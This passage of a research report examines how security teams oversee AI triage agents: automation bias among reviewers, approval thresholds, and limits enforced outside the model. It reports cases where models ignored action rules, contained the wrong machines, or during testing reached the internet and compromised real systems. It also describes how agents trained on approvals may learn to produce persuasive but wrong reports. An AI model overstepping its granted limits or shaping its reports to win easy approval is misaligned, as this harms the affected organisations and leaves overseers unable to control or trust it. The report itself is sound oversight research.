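Accepting every verdict is best if a missed attack is less than about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. Reviewing with the verdict visible is best if it is between about 5 and 14 times as bad, and reviewing with the verdict hidden is best above about 14 times.

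The trial paid analysts based on their speed and score, with four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. Under those rules, informed analysts were right to rely on the agent and would have scored slightly better on these 20 emails by relying on it completely. But few organisations would consider a successful phishing attack only four times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed attack is 100 times as bad, the informed group's reliance on the agent doubled the harm.

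The informed analysts hadn't stopped looking at the emails, either. If they had accepted 60% of the "not malicious" verdicts unread and judged the other emails as the control group did, they would have raised false alarms on 14% of the harmless emails, as they did in the trial, but caught only 33% of the planted missed attacks, rather than the 54% they did catch. They seem to have demanded stronger evidence before disagreeing with the agent, which is reasonable for people who know that 95% of these verdicts are correct.

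The answer also depends on how often the agent is wrong. In the hypothetical SOC with 3,000 alerts a day, only one benign verdict in 892 was a missed attack. If analysts there made errors at the same rates as in the trial, the break-even points would rise from 5 and 14 to about 230 and 645. Even if a missed attack were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, reviewing every benign verdict would do more harm than good. So the same behaviour can be a harmful bias in one SOC and sensible in another, and analysts can't tell which it is without knowing the agent's error rate.

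### Whether people should review benign verdicts

Bono argues that people should stop reviewing emails that the agent judges harmless, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts and reviewing them takes time but adds little protection. But Bono understates how well the analysts did, since they caught more than half of the attacks that had been deliberately labeled harmless, even after reading a convincing reason to dismiss them. However, the agent had originally judged these emails correctly. An email that fools a real agent may also look harmless to a person, so reviewers might catch fewer of the agent's real mistakes.

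In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers should instead respond to reviewers' tendency to agree by redesigning agents around the people who supervise them, treating those people's needs as no less important than the agent's capability. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because agents currently produce plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, then ask for approval again and again. Reviewers respond by approving quickly and lose touch with the work, which makes them less able to catch the next mistake.

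They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on reviewers' approvals, tired reviewers will reward confident, easy-to-skim reports, and the agent will produce more of them. Such reports are harder to question. Microsoft advertises that its alert triage agent learns from analysts' feedback. If analysts accept nearly half of the agent's missed attacks, as they did in the trial, some of that feedback will reinforce those mistakes.

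Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the person must keep track of. The second is that better explanations and logs will be enough. They agree that these help, but say that a tired reviewer may not read them and that wrong explanations can be persuasive. The third is that better-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary. They answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, while safety rules require supervision now.

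The Microsoft trial partly supports them. The control group caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly missed, so the analysts had the skill to catch them, and the verdicts (or the order of the emails) kept many analysts from using it. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper. It collects remedies from other fields and adds a few, but doesn't test whether they would bring the catch rate back to 83% without unacceptable drawbacks.

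Both sides would also reserve expert attention for certain decisions. Mitchell and colleagues, who regard that attention as scarce, would use it where human judgement is needed, while Bono would use it on malicious verdicts. They disagree mainly over whether closing an alert as benign needs human judgement, and a SOC can't settle that without knowing how many real attacks its agent closes by mistake.

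### What practitioners expect

People who work in SOCs worry about the same problem. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them, and all had used language models. Each rated five risks: invented information, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of sensitive data, and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest ratings in almost every interview, chiefly because it could lead to missed attacks.

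Most of the practitioners blamed over-reliance on people more than on the technology. From their comments, Thurner and colleagues identified seven human factors:

- Lack of expertise: analysts who know less about a subject trust suggestions more.
- Familiarisation: constant use makes people less able to check independently.
- Normalisation: behaviour drifts towards uncritical acceptance as trust grows.
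- Time pressure: accepting the output is a shortcut through a heavy workload.
- Burnout and fatigue: exhausted people have less capacity to evaluate what they read.
- Presentation: models can give coherent explanations for wrong answers.
- Shared responsibility: people feel less accountable when a system shares the decision.

A SOC manager described how the drift could happen. People come to trust a language model in daily life, then start using it at work, where it also does well. One day they skip a review because that is easier, and then they skip more. Eventually the model makes more and more of the decisions, "and we are not even noticing it". Thurner and colleagues classed this as a concern that practitioners anticipated, so the manager wasn't reporting something that had happened in their SOC. But a few practitioners admitted that they don't always check a model's output.

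The practitioners had not yet put most of their proposed remedies into practice. Many wanted models to give reasons and sources, although one engineer warned that a model can give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. Some used human review as standard practice and hoped to introduce awareness training. One said that security people are good at solving technical problems but bad at solving human ones.

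The interviews record opinions, so they can't show how common over-reliance is or which of the seven factors matters most. The researchers themselves put over-reliance on the list of risks, which may have made it more prominent. Most participants also came from Western Europe.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Making analysts record their own judgement before they see an agent's verdict can limit the agent's influence. This is a cognitive forcing function, a kind of design that has reduced overreliance more than explanations alone. But such designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier research, describes a test in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

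Trials of doctors better show what happens after people have committed to an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave up the correct answer.

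When none of the AI's cited sources seemed to support its wrong answer, doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one seemed to support it, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The doctors themselves rated the sources, so those already wavering may have been more inclined to find support. Even so, deciding first offered little protection against a wrong answer with convincing evidence. The deployment record in the late-night login example is this kind of evidence.

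Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so they couldn't measure how much deciding first helped. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 doctors working through written cases. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better. Among those who decided first, seeing the AI's analysis lowered their scores on these decisions in 8% of cases and raised them in 36%.

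Deciding first is meant to help when the agent is wrong, which Everett and colleagues didn't set out to test, so their result doesn't refute the case for it. The AI scored 87% on its own, and the researchers planted no errors, so following it was usually wise. The Microsoft trial also found that analysts do well to follow an accurate agent.

The study also found that when doctors decided first, the AI read their answers before giving its supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. A SOC that asks analysts to decide first should therefore keep their answers from the agent until it has given its verdict.

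The larger obstacle is effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that most reduced over-reliance were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome. In a SOC, deciding first means investigating the alert by hand, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Deciding first makes sense for a small sample of alerts, or for those where a mistake would be especially serious.

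### Second reviewers and lighter workloads

A SOC could also have two people review each verdict. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that the analyst's own SOC already requires two people to approve a playbook, which is a written procedure for responding to an incident. The Microsoft trial's error rates allow a rough estimate of how much a second reviewer might help with verdicts. The estimate assumes that the SOC escalates an email if either reviewer objects and that the reviewers' errors are independent.

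| Reviewers | Missed attacks among emails the agent marked harmless | Harmless emails escalated |
|---|---|---|
| One who sees the verdict | 46% | 14% |
| Two who see the verdict | 21% | 26% |
| One who sees it and one who doesn't | 8% | 44% |

Two reviewers who read the same persuasive rationale will probably make some of the same mistakes, so 21% is optimistic. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, adding a second crew member made no difference to errors of either kind. Hiding the verdict from the second reviewer should make their errors more independent, but it requires a full investigation and would lead the SOC to escalate nearly half of its harmless emails. No study described here has tested this arrangement in a SOC.

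The evidence for having people review fewer verdicts is more indirect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce work faster than people can check it and repeated requests for approval make review reflexive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a study of hospital radiologists in which two of three departments found the AI's advice so demanding to assess that they stopped using it. The paper suggests that an AI could reduce this burden by sometimes giving no recommendation.

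A lighter workload may be necessary for careful review, but it isn't enough. The analysts in the Microsoft trial had only 25 emails each, and almost half of the informed group still missed the planted attack, although the pay scheme encouraged them to hurry. Reducing the load also means someone must decide which verdicts to leave unreviewed. Closing all the benign ones without review removes the most work, but any attacks the agent missed will be among them.

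### Training, experience and warnings

General training in how AI fails doesn't make people immune to its mistakes, although practitioners often suggest training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

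Doctors who received only correct recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over six cases, three of which contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, scores on them fell by about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician, a medical news service, reports that about 70% of the doctors chose to do so. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. More specific training helped in Skitka's experiment, but only against commission errors.

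Professional experience helped more in one study of radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
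|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with correct advice, so a SOC that judged its reviewers by average accuracy might not notice the difference between them. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Assigning senior analysts to review an agent's work should therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

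Warnings about particular cases have better evidence behind them than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors who had received AI training. Each assessed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light that showed how reliable each recommendation was. The traffic light was based on ratings from three language models from different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true gain could be from about 1 to 14 points.

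A SOC could add such a traffic light without slowing its analysts much, but it might work less well there than in the trial. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. But when an agent makes a mistake on its own, other models often make it too, and the light would then be green for a missed attack. The trial also tested both cues together, so we can't tell how much the traffic light contributed by itself.

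### Losing the skill to check

All of these remedies depend on reviewers who could do the investigation themselves. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do, the less practice its operators get for the times they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and cite research that links sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and fading skills. Much of that research covers other kinds of work, such as essay writing, and some relies on people's own reports.

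In the Microsoft trial, Bono found that analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the attacks than their more senior colleagues, after allowing for the agent's effect. Bono attributes this to junior analysts spending more of their working day on reported phishing emails. If so, recent practice mattered more on this task than years in the profession, and an agent that takes over the task will remove that practice. However, the analysts reported their own experience, and other differences between the groups could explain the result.

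Beginners may have the most to lose because they might never acquire the skill. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that a SOC could raise a generation that can no longer function without language models. Other practitioners saw benefits for beginners. The security chief of an international company that uses a language model to train new employees said that they now learn the job much faster. Some practitioners also thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, which would mean that the people who benefit most from an agent are also the least able to check it.

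Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks, but they don't test how much practice people need. In a SOC, analysts could triage a share of alerts with the agent's verdict hidden, which would also provide independent judgements to compare with the agent's. They also suggest that the people who review an agent shouldn't be those who benefit from approving its output, and that employers should drop targets that reward speed. Measuring SOC analysts by the number of tickets they close encourages them to agree with the agent.

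### Distrust after false alarms

Reviewers can also trust an agent too little. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed people triaging a sequence of simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Those who met misleading recommendations early tended to keep checking and overriding the tool, even after it improved. Those who saw it succeed early often came to accept its recommendations almost automatically. Once formed, either habit seldom changed except after a serious failure. People were also more likely to accept assertive recommendations than hedged ones, even if they had been sceptical before.

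These findings are plausible but weakly supported. Malamas and Koutras don't state how many people took part, and not all of them were security analysts. They also say that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, which makes it unclear how some participants saw errors earlier than others. If the pattern is real, an agent's first weeks in a SOC matter a great deal, and a run of early successes may be as harmful as early mistakes.

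*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), an older study, measured the effect of false alarms more carefully. Its 52 participants, mostly students, triaged alerts about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. Half of the 50 alerts were false alarms for one group, and 86% were for the other. No AI recommended a decision, so the results show how people respond to an unreliable source of alerts.

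The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. The median share of their escalated alerts that were real attacks was only a third, compared with 80% in the other group. Most of this gap arose because they had far more harmless alerts to escalate by mistake, not because their judgement was worse. Judging by the published averages, they wrongly escalated about 23% of the harmless alerts they saw, and the other group about 28%. Both groups were right about three-quarters of the time overall.

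In the experiment, people caught an average of 69% of attacks when there were many false alarms and 78% when there were fewer. The difference was not significant and, with about 25 people in each group, could be due to chance. The paper cites an earlier study of phishing emails in which people did catch a smaller share of attacks, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless. The experiment's sessions lasted about an hour, which is probably too short for the weariness that builds up over months of false alarms.

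Most practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues wanted language models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That would reduce missed attacks at first. But in the hypothetical SOC with 3,000 alerts a day, eleven of every twelve malicious verdicts were already false alarms, a higher rate than the students faced. Adding more would make analysts more likely to dismiss every malicious verdict. Analysts also dismiss verdicts that aren't clearly wrong. Of the seven malicious verdicts that analysts in the university SOC closed as benign, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* counts only one as a clear error by the agent and describes the other six as judgement calls.

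## Deciding what an agent may do without approval

Reviewers miss some of an agent's mistakes, so a SOC also has to limit the harm a missed mistake can do. Bounded authority means setting limits on what an agent may do without approval and enforcing them outside the model. The agent can propose any action, and ordinary software then carries it out, holds it for a person to approve, or refuses it.

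### Five separate powers

An agent in a SOC can safely hold some powers and not others, so a single level is too coarse to describe its independence. People often use one anyway. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, for instance, grades AI systems from 0, for those that only answer requests, to 4, for those that plan, act and learn continuously. The table covers the main powers separately, using the late-night login as an example.

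| Power | Example | What a mistake affects | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Search the laptop's logs | Nothing directly | Nothing |
| Recommending | Advise closing the alert | Nothing until somebody acts on it | Rejecting the advice |
| Closing | Close the alert | Whatever the intruder can reach | Reopening the alert, if anyone has a reason to |
| Containing | Isolate the laptop or lock the account | One employee, or everyone who uses a shared server | Reconnecting it, though lost work stays lost |
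| Changing rules | Suppress all alerts about the program | Every machine, now and later | Deleting the rule and rechecking everything it hid |

Closing an alert ends the investigation, so an intruder who set it off keeps their access. Nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, as an employee would within minutes if their laptop were wrongly taken offline. Bono's proposal that people stop reviewing benign verdicts would therefore give the agent a serious power, even though closing alerts doesn't stop any machine from working.

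Containment actions differ in how easily they can be undone and how much they affect. Quarantining a file moves it somewhere it can't run, and an analyst can restore it, but deleting the file may be permanent. Isolating one laptop affects one person, while isolating a payment server stops sales. A suppression rule has the widest reach because it closes future alerts.

A reasonable starting point is to rank actions by how many systems they affect and how easily people can reverse them. An agent can read data and make recommendations freely, and it can isolate single machines when the evidence is strong enough. It should close alerts on its own only where the SOC has measured how many attacks the agent misses. People should approve deletions, rule changes and any action on shared servers.

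### The threshold for automatic containment

How strong the evidence must be depends on two costs. D is the cost of needless disruption, which the organisation pays if it isolates a machine and the activity was harmless. M is the cost of a missed attack, or more exactly the loss that isolating the machine would have prevented. If the probability of an attack is p, isolating the machine costs (1 − p)D on average, and leaving it alone costs pM. Isolating it is cheaper when

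(1 − p)D < pM

which rearranges to

p > D / (D + M)

Here are two invented cases.

| | Office laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Needless disruption (D) | $200 | $100,000 |
| Missed attack (M) | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Threshold | 200 / 50,200 = 0.4% | 100,000 / 400,000 = 25% |

Isolating the payment server requires far stronger evidence than isolating the laptop, even though an attack on the server would cost more, because taking the server offline costs a third as much as the attack. In the hypothetical SOC with 3,000 alerts a day, a malicious verdict meant about an 8% chance of an attack, which is enough to isolate the laptop but not the server.

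The laptop's 0.4% threshold is below the 1% base rate in that SOC, so the SOC would isolate a laptop after every alert without investigating any of them. The cost of disruption would rise well above $200 per laptop once hundreds of employees were offline and waiting for the same help desk. If several alerts come from one attack, counting $50,000 for each also overstates the benefit. The formula works for a single decision, but a SOC has to estimate D and M for the whole policy.

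The formula also needs an accurate p, and an overconfident agent can make the wrong choice for both machines. The agent that counted one lookup three times put the chance of an attack at 91% when it was 9%. It would isolate the payment server, at an average cost of about $91,000, when leaving it connected would cost about $28,000. The agent that counted one deployment record three times put the chance at 0.1% when it was 9%. It would leave the laptop connected, at an average cost of about $4,500, when isolating it would cost about $180.

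Few SOCs have seen enough attacks on their payment server to calibrate an agent's scores against past cases. A safer trigger for acting without approval is a condition that software can check and whose accuracy the SOC has measured, such as an alert for a known password-stealing tool that has been correct 95 times out of 100.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

Models don't reliably follow limits written into their instructions, though this is the easiest way to limit an agent. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 closed incidents from a financial-sector SOC. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each drew up a response plan for every incident, choosing from five actions. Two of these, isolating a machine and restoring one, needed approval because they can interrupt business or destroy evidence. A plan broke the rules if it included either action without an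 approval on record.

36% of Claude's plans and 54% of GPT-5.2's broke the rules when the instructions left them out. Adding the rules lowered GPT-5.2's figure to 47% but raised Claude's to 87%. Naming the restricted actions may have made Claude more likely to suggest them. A simple rule-checking program then removed 466 unapproved actions from the plans, including 431 restorations.

The program was bound to succeed, since it applied the same rules that Barbieri and colleagues used to count violations. The violation rates also sound worse than they are, because the models could only make recommendations and a manager might well have approved some of the restorations. The program can also send such actions to a person, which would keep the good suggestions. But the same text changed the two models' behaviour in opposite directions, so a SOC can't assume that a written rule limits an agent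 at all.

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, describe a stricter design in which the model never writes a command. It can only choose an action from a fixed list and name a target. The list allows it to block a network address, stop a program, quarantine or delete a file, disable an account, or run a script that the system's managing software has prepared. Ordinary software then does the following:

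1. It checks that the action is on the list.
2. It checks that the target has the right form, such as a valid network address.
3. It fills in a prepared command for the machine's operating system.
4. It scans the finished command for forbidden programs and dangerous characters.

The software can also hold every action for approval. It limits how many actions the agent can take in each round and makes the agent wait before acting on the same target again for the same reason.

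In a live test with three simulated attacks and 54 alerts, the agent proposed 41 actions, and the software held all of them for approval. During the first attack, which used password guessing, the agent correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. During the second, it proposed stopping a program but took the target from the wrong field, and the check on the target's format would have rejected the action. In the third, an intruder was using a valid account. The agent proposed blocking the intruder's address four times but never disabling the account.

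Koutidis and colleagues conclude that their limits contained both kinds of error. This is convincing for the error of choosing the wrong target, but the four proposals in the third attack were on the list and correctly formed. Although blocking the address would have done little harm, the intruder could have returned from another address with the same account. Checks like these prevent malformed or forbidden commands, but they would still allow a well-formed command to isolate the wrong server.

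### How often agents contain the wrong thing

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured wrongful containment directly. Four models each handled 40 simulated incidents in which an attacker sent a phishing email, used the stolen password, moved to other machines and tried to steal data. The agent could search logs and read emails and alerts, and it could isolate machines, block web domains and reset accounts without approval. It had 15 steps, and the attack continued while it investigated.

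| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Containments made after checking trusted evidence about the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often contained something harmless too. Barnes concludes that the models lack restraint, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which waited longest, showed more restraint than GPT-5.2.

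Much of Claude's advantage came from acting less often. It took containment action in 25 incidents and made at least one mistake in 18 of them, or 72%. The other models' rates ranged from 70 to 83%. Claude took no containment action in 15 incidents, all of which were real attacks. The benchmark doesn't penalise this, but a security operations centre would.

The models usually acted without first checking trusted evidence about the target. A check would have taken a step or two and might have prevented many of the mistakes. This is a better reason for concern than the wrong containments alone, which don't prove that the models were too quick to act. The models made roughly three wrong containments for every seven right ones, and a 70% chance of being right is far above the threshold for containing an office laptop.

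The rates may not carry over to a working SOC. Every incident contained planted text meant to mislead the agent, the sample was small, and all four models date from 2025. Barnes also had no results from human analysts for comparison.

### Limiting repeated mistakes

Agents can act much faster than people notice their mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 1,200 actions an hour, 1% of them are wrong, and people need two hours to notice. By then, the agent has taken 2,400 actions, including 24 wrong ones. With a cap of 50 actions an hour, it would have taken 100, including one wrong one.

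The cap doesn't make the agent more accurate, and it holds back 2,300 actions, nearly all of them correct. It suits an agent that normally isolates a few machines an hour, because reaching 50 would be a sign that something had gone wrong. An agent that needs to take 1,200 actions an hour would require a different limit.

The example also assumes that mistakes occur at random. Mitiga's *I've Been Letting Machines Make Security Decisions for 15 Years* (2026), a security vendor's blog post by a practitioner who has built fraud-detection systems, argues that an agent can make the same mistake ten thousand times in a minute, whereas an analyst makes a handful of mostly unrelated mistakes per shift. If an outdated lookup made every action wrong, the agent in the example would take 2,400 wrong actions without the cap and 100 with it. Mitiga therefore recommends hard limits and automatic stops triggered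 when the agent itself behaves unusually.

These are the main controls, with invented settings.

| Control | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | The agent can isolate 50 machines an hour, and further cases go to a person | An attacker could use up the cap with decoys |
| Automatic stop | The agent loses the power to contain if people reverse 3 of its last 20 actions | It responds only to mistakes that somebody notices |
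| Staged release | A new rule applies to 1% of machines for a day, then 10%, then all of them | It delays urgent changes |
| Expiry | An account lock ends after eight hours unless a person renews it | It can let a real intruder back in |
| Rollback | Software saves each setting before changing it and can restore it | It can't recover lost sales or stolen data |

The right control depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Automatic expiry is safer for suppression rules than for account locks, because the alerts return when a suppression rule lapses. An automatic stop triggered by people reversing the agent's mistakes works reasonably well for containment but badly for closed alerts, which people seldom reopen. A SOC that lets an agent close alerts therefore needs another way to find the agent's mistakes.

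### Two failures of automated security systems

Automated security systems have already repeated mistakes on a large scale. Two of the best-known examples are the Microsoft Entra lockouts of April 2025 and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, though no language-model agent caused either.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) quotes a statement that Microsoft's support staff sent to customers. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft found that it had been logging some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in, instead of only information about the tokens. It fixed the logging and cancelled the tokens as a precaution. In doing so, it accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked, and Entra, Microsoft's service for managing accounts and logins, blocked accounts that it now classed as at risk.

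Microsoft dated the alerts to the early hours of Sunday 20 April, UTC. But the article's author, an administrator whose account Entra had blocked, found the event in the logs at 05:01 on the Saturday. The statement doesn't give the number of blocked accounts.

Cancelling the tokens was sensible containment. The lockouts happened because a second automated system acted on alerts that the first had generated by mistake. A cap set by each customer might not have helped, since the administrator's organisation had only one blocked account, which wouldn't look unusual, though other organisations had several. Microsoft was better placed to notice the pattern because it could compare many customers.

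The CrowdStrike failure was much larger. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs on customers' computers and monitors them for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update to Falcon's detection settings at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. The update crashed Windows computers that received it, and CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million systems were affected.

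CrowdStrike's Content Validator, a program that checks updates before release, had a bug and passed a faulty update. CrowdStrike explains that it relied on a stress test from March, on four earlier updates of the same type that had worked, and on "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". The company accepted the program's output partly because earlier updates had caused no trouble, which is close to automation bias.

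CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon software in stages, starting with its own computers. It didn't do this for detection settings because it wanted to update them quickly, but it later promised to stage those releases too. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected computers and CrowdStrike had waited for them to report back, the update would have crashed only about 80,000 machines.

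Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair the others. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that ten days later, on 29 July, the number of its Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. The company also states that these detection settings are separate from the AI in its product.

Language-model agents have exceeded their limits during testing in several documented incidents. *Don't Anoint the Agents* (Trent, 2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that agents under test had reached the public internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic found test runs in which its models had reached real systems that they weren't supposed to touch, and AISI found unsanctioned actions against real organisations. These incidents show that developers can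 be wrong about where an agent's limits are, although none involved a SOC agent isolating the wrong machine. A SOC should therefore try to make its agent exceed its limits before relying on those limits.

### Whether there is time to ask a person

Requiring approval gives an attacker more time. Suppose an alert has a 40% chance of being a real attack, a person takes half an hour to decide, and one attack in ten does its full damage in that time. The table uses the earlier costs and assumes that the person then decides correctly.

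| | Average cost of isolating at once | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | 0.6 × $200 = $120 | 0.4 × 0.1 × $50,000 = $2,000 |
| Payment server | 0.6 × $100,000 = $60,000 | 0.4 × 0.1 × $300,000 = $12,000 |

The SOC should isolate the laptop immediately but ask a person before isolating the server. For the server, waiting would still have the lower expected loss unless more than half of attacks did their damage within the half hour.

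Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* that organisations worry too much about disruption. According to CrowdStrike figures that Hutchins cites, attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Some alerts, such as those for programs that copy passwords from a computer's memory, are seldom false. When one of these fires, Hutchins would have the computer isolated and the account locked automatically, because a SOC can always reconnect a computer but "can't un-ransom a network".

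Hutchins nevertheless denies that defenders need AI to match attackers' speed. Worms spread automatically long before language models, and in 2003 the number of computers infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. Attackers were also getting faster before ChatGPT appeared. Standard security software can already isolate a computer by a fixed rule, which is quicker than waiting for a language model to read the evidence. The slowest step often comes after triage, when other departments debate what to do, and an AI agent that only speeds up triage doesn't shorten that debate. Hutchins would rather prevent attacks, for example by storing passwords where an intruder can't copy them.

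This is a good argument for fixed rules where alerts are reliable and the response causes little disruption. The threshold formula also favours acting at once under those conditions. The argument applies less well to the late-night login, where somebody has to investigate how the events fit together. An agent could help with that investigation without having the power to contain anything. Hutchins's claim that attackers rarely use AI may soon be out of date, but the case for fixed rules doesn't depend on it. The Entra lockouts show that minor, reversible actions can cause major disruption when a system takes many of them by mistake.

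Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, by Steve Tidwell, a threat-management director in the aerospace and defence industry, objects to approval for a different reason. Tidwell argues that people can't check an agent that processes thousands of data points a second, so their approval becomes a rubber stamp that adds delay and false reassurance. People should instead oversee the limits on the agent. Tidwell would widen an agent's authority in four stages:

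1. The organisation registers the agent and records its normal behaviour.
2. The agent makes recommendations, and a person approves each one.
3. It acts alone within restricted workflows.
4. It handles complex tasks alone, and automatic switches cut off its authority if its behaviour looks wrong.

Tidwell gives no measurements, and the argument fits containment less well than other work. A SOC that isolates a few machines a day can give each decision proper attention, however fast its agent reads logs. Approval is still a weak safeguard, though it is more than a formality. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts rejected 46% of the planted false alarms. If those verdicts had been requests to isolate a machine, approval would have stopped nearly half of the wrong ones.

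The last of Tidwell's stages also relies on software to recognise when the agent has gone wrong. Trent accepts that a SOC may need an automatic switch to cut off an agent quickly, but warns against using more agents to supervise agents, since each supervising agent also needs supervision. Trent prefers "least agency", which limits both what an agent can access and how far it may go without asking. A named person should remain accountable for each agent, because an organisation can't tell a regulator or a victim that the model made the decision.

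### Laws and official guidance

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
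- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Awareness is the weakest of these protections. In Skitka's second experiment, it reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The power to override or stop a system is more useful, but only to someone who suspects a mistake. Article 14 has a stricter rule for some systems that identify people from biometric data. In general, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

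These duties don't yet apply. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Many SOC agents will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers "safety components", and ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* also narrowed the definition of a safety component. The system's intended purpose, as its provider defines it, must now be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health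 and safety or to property.

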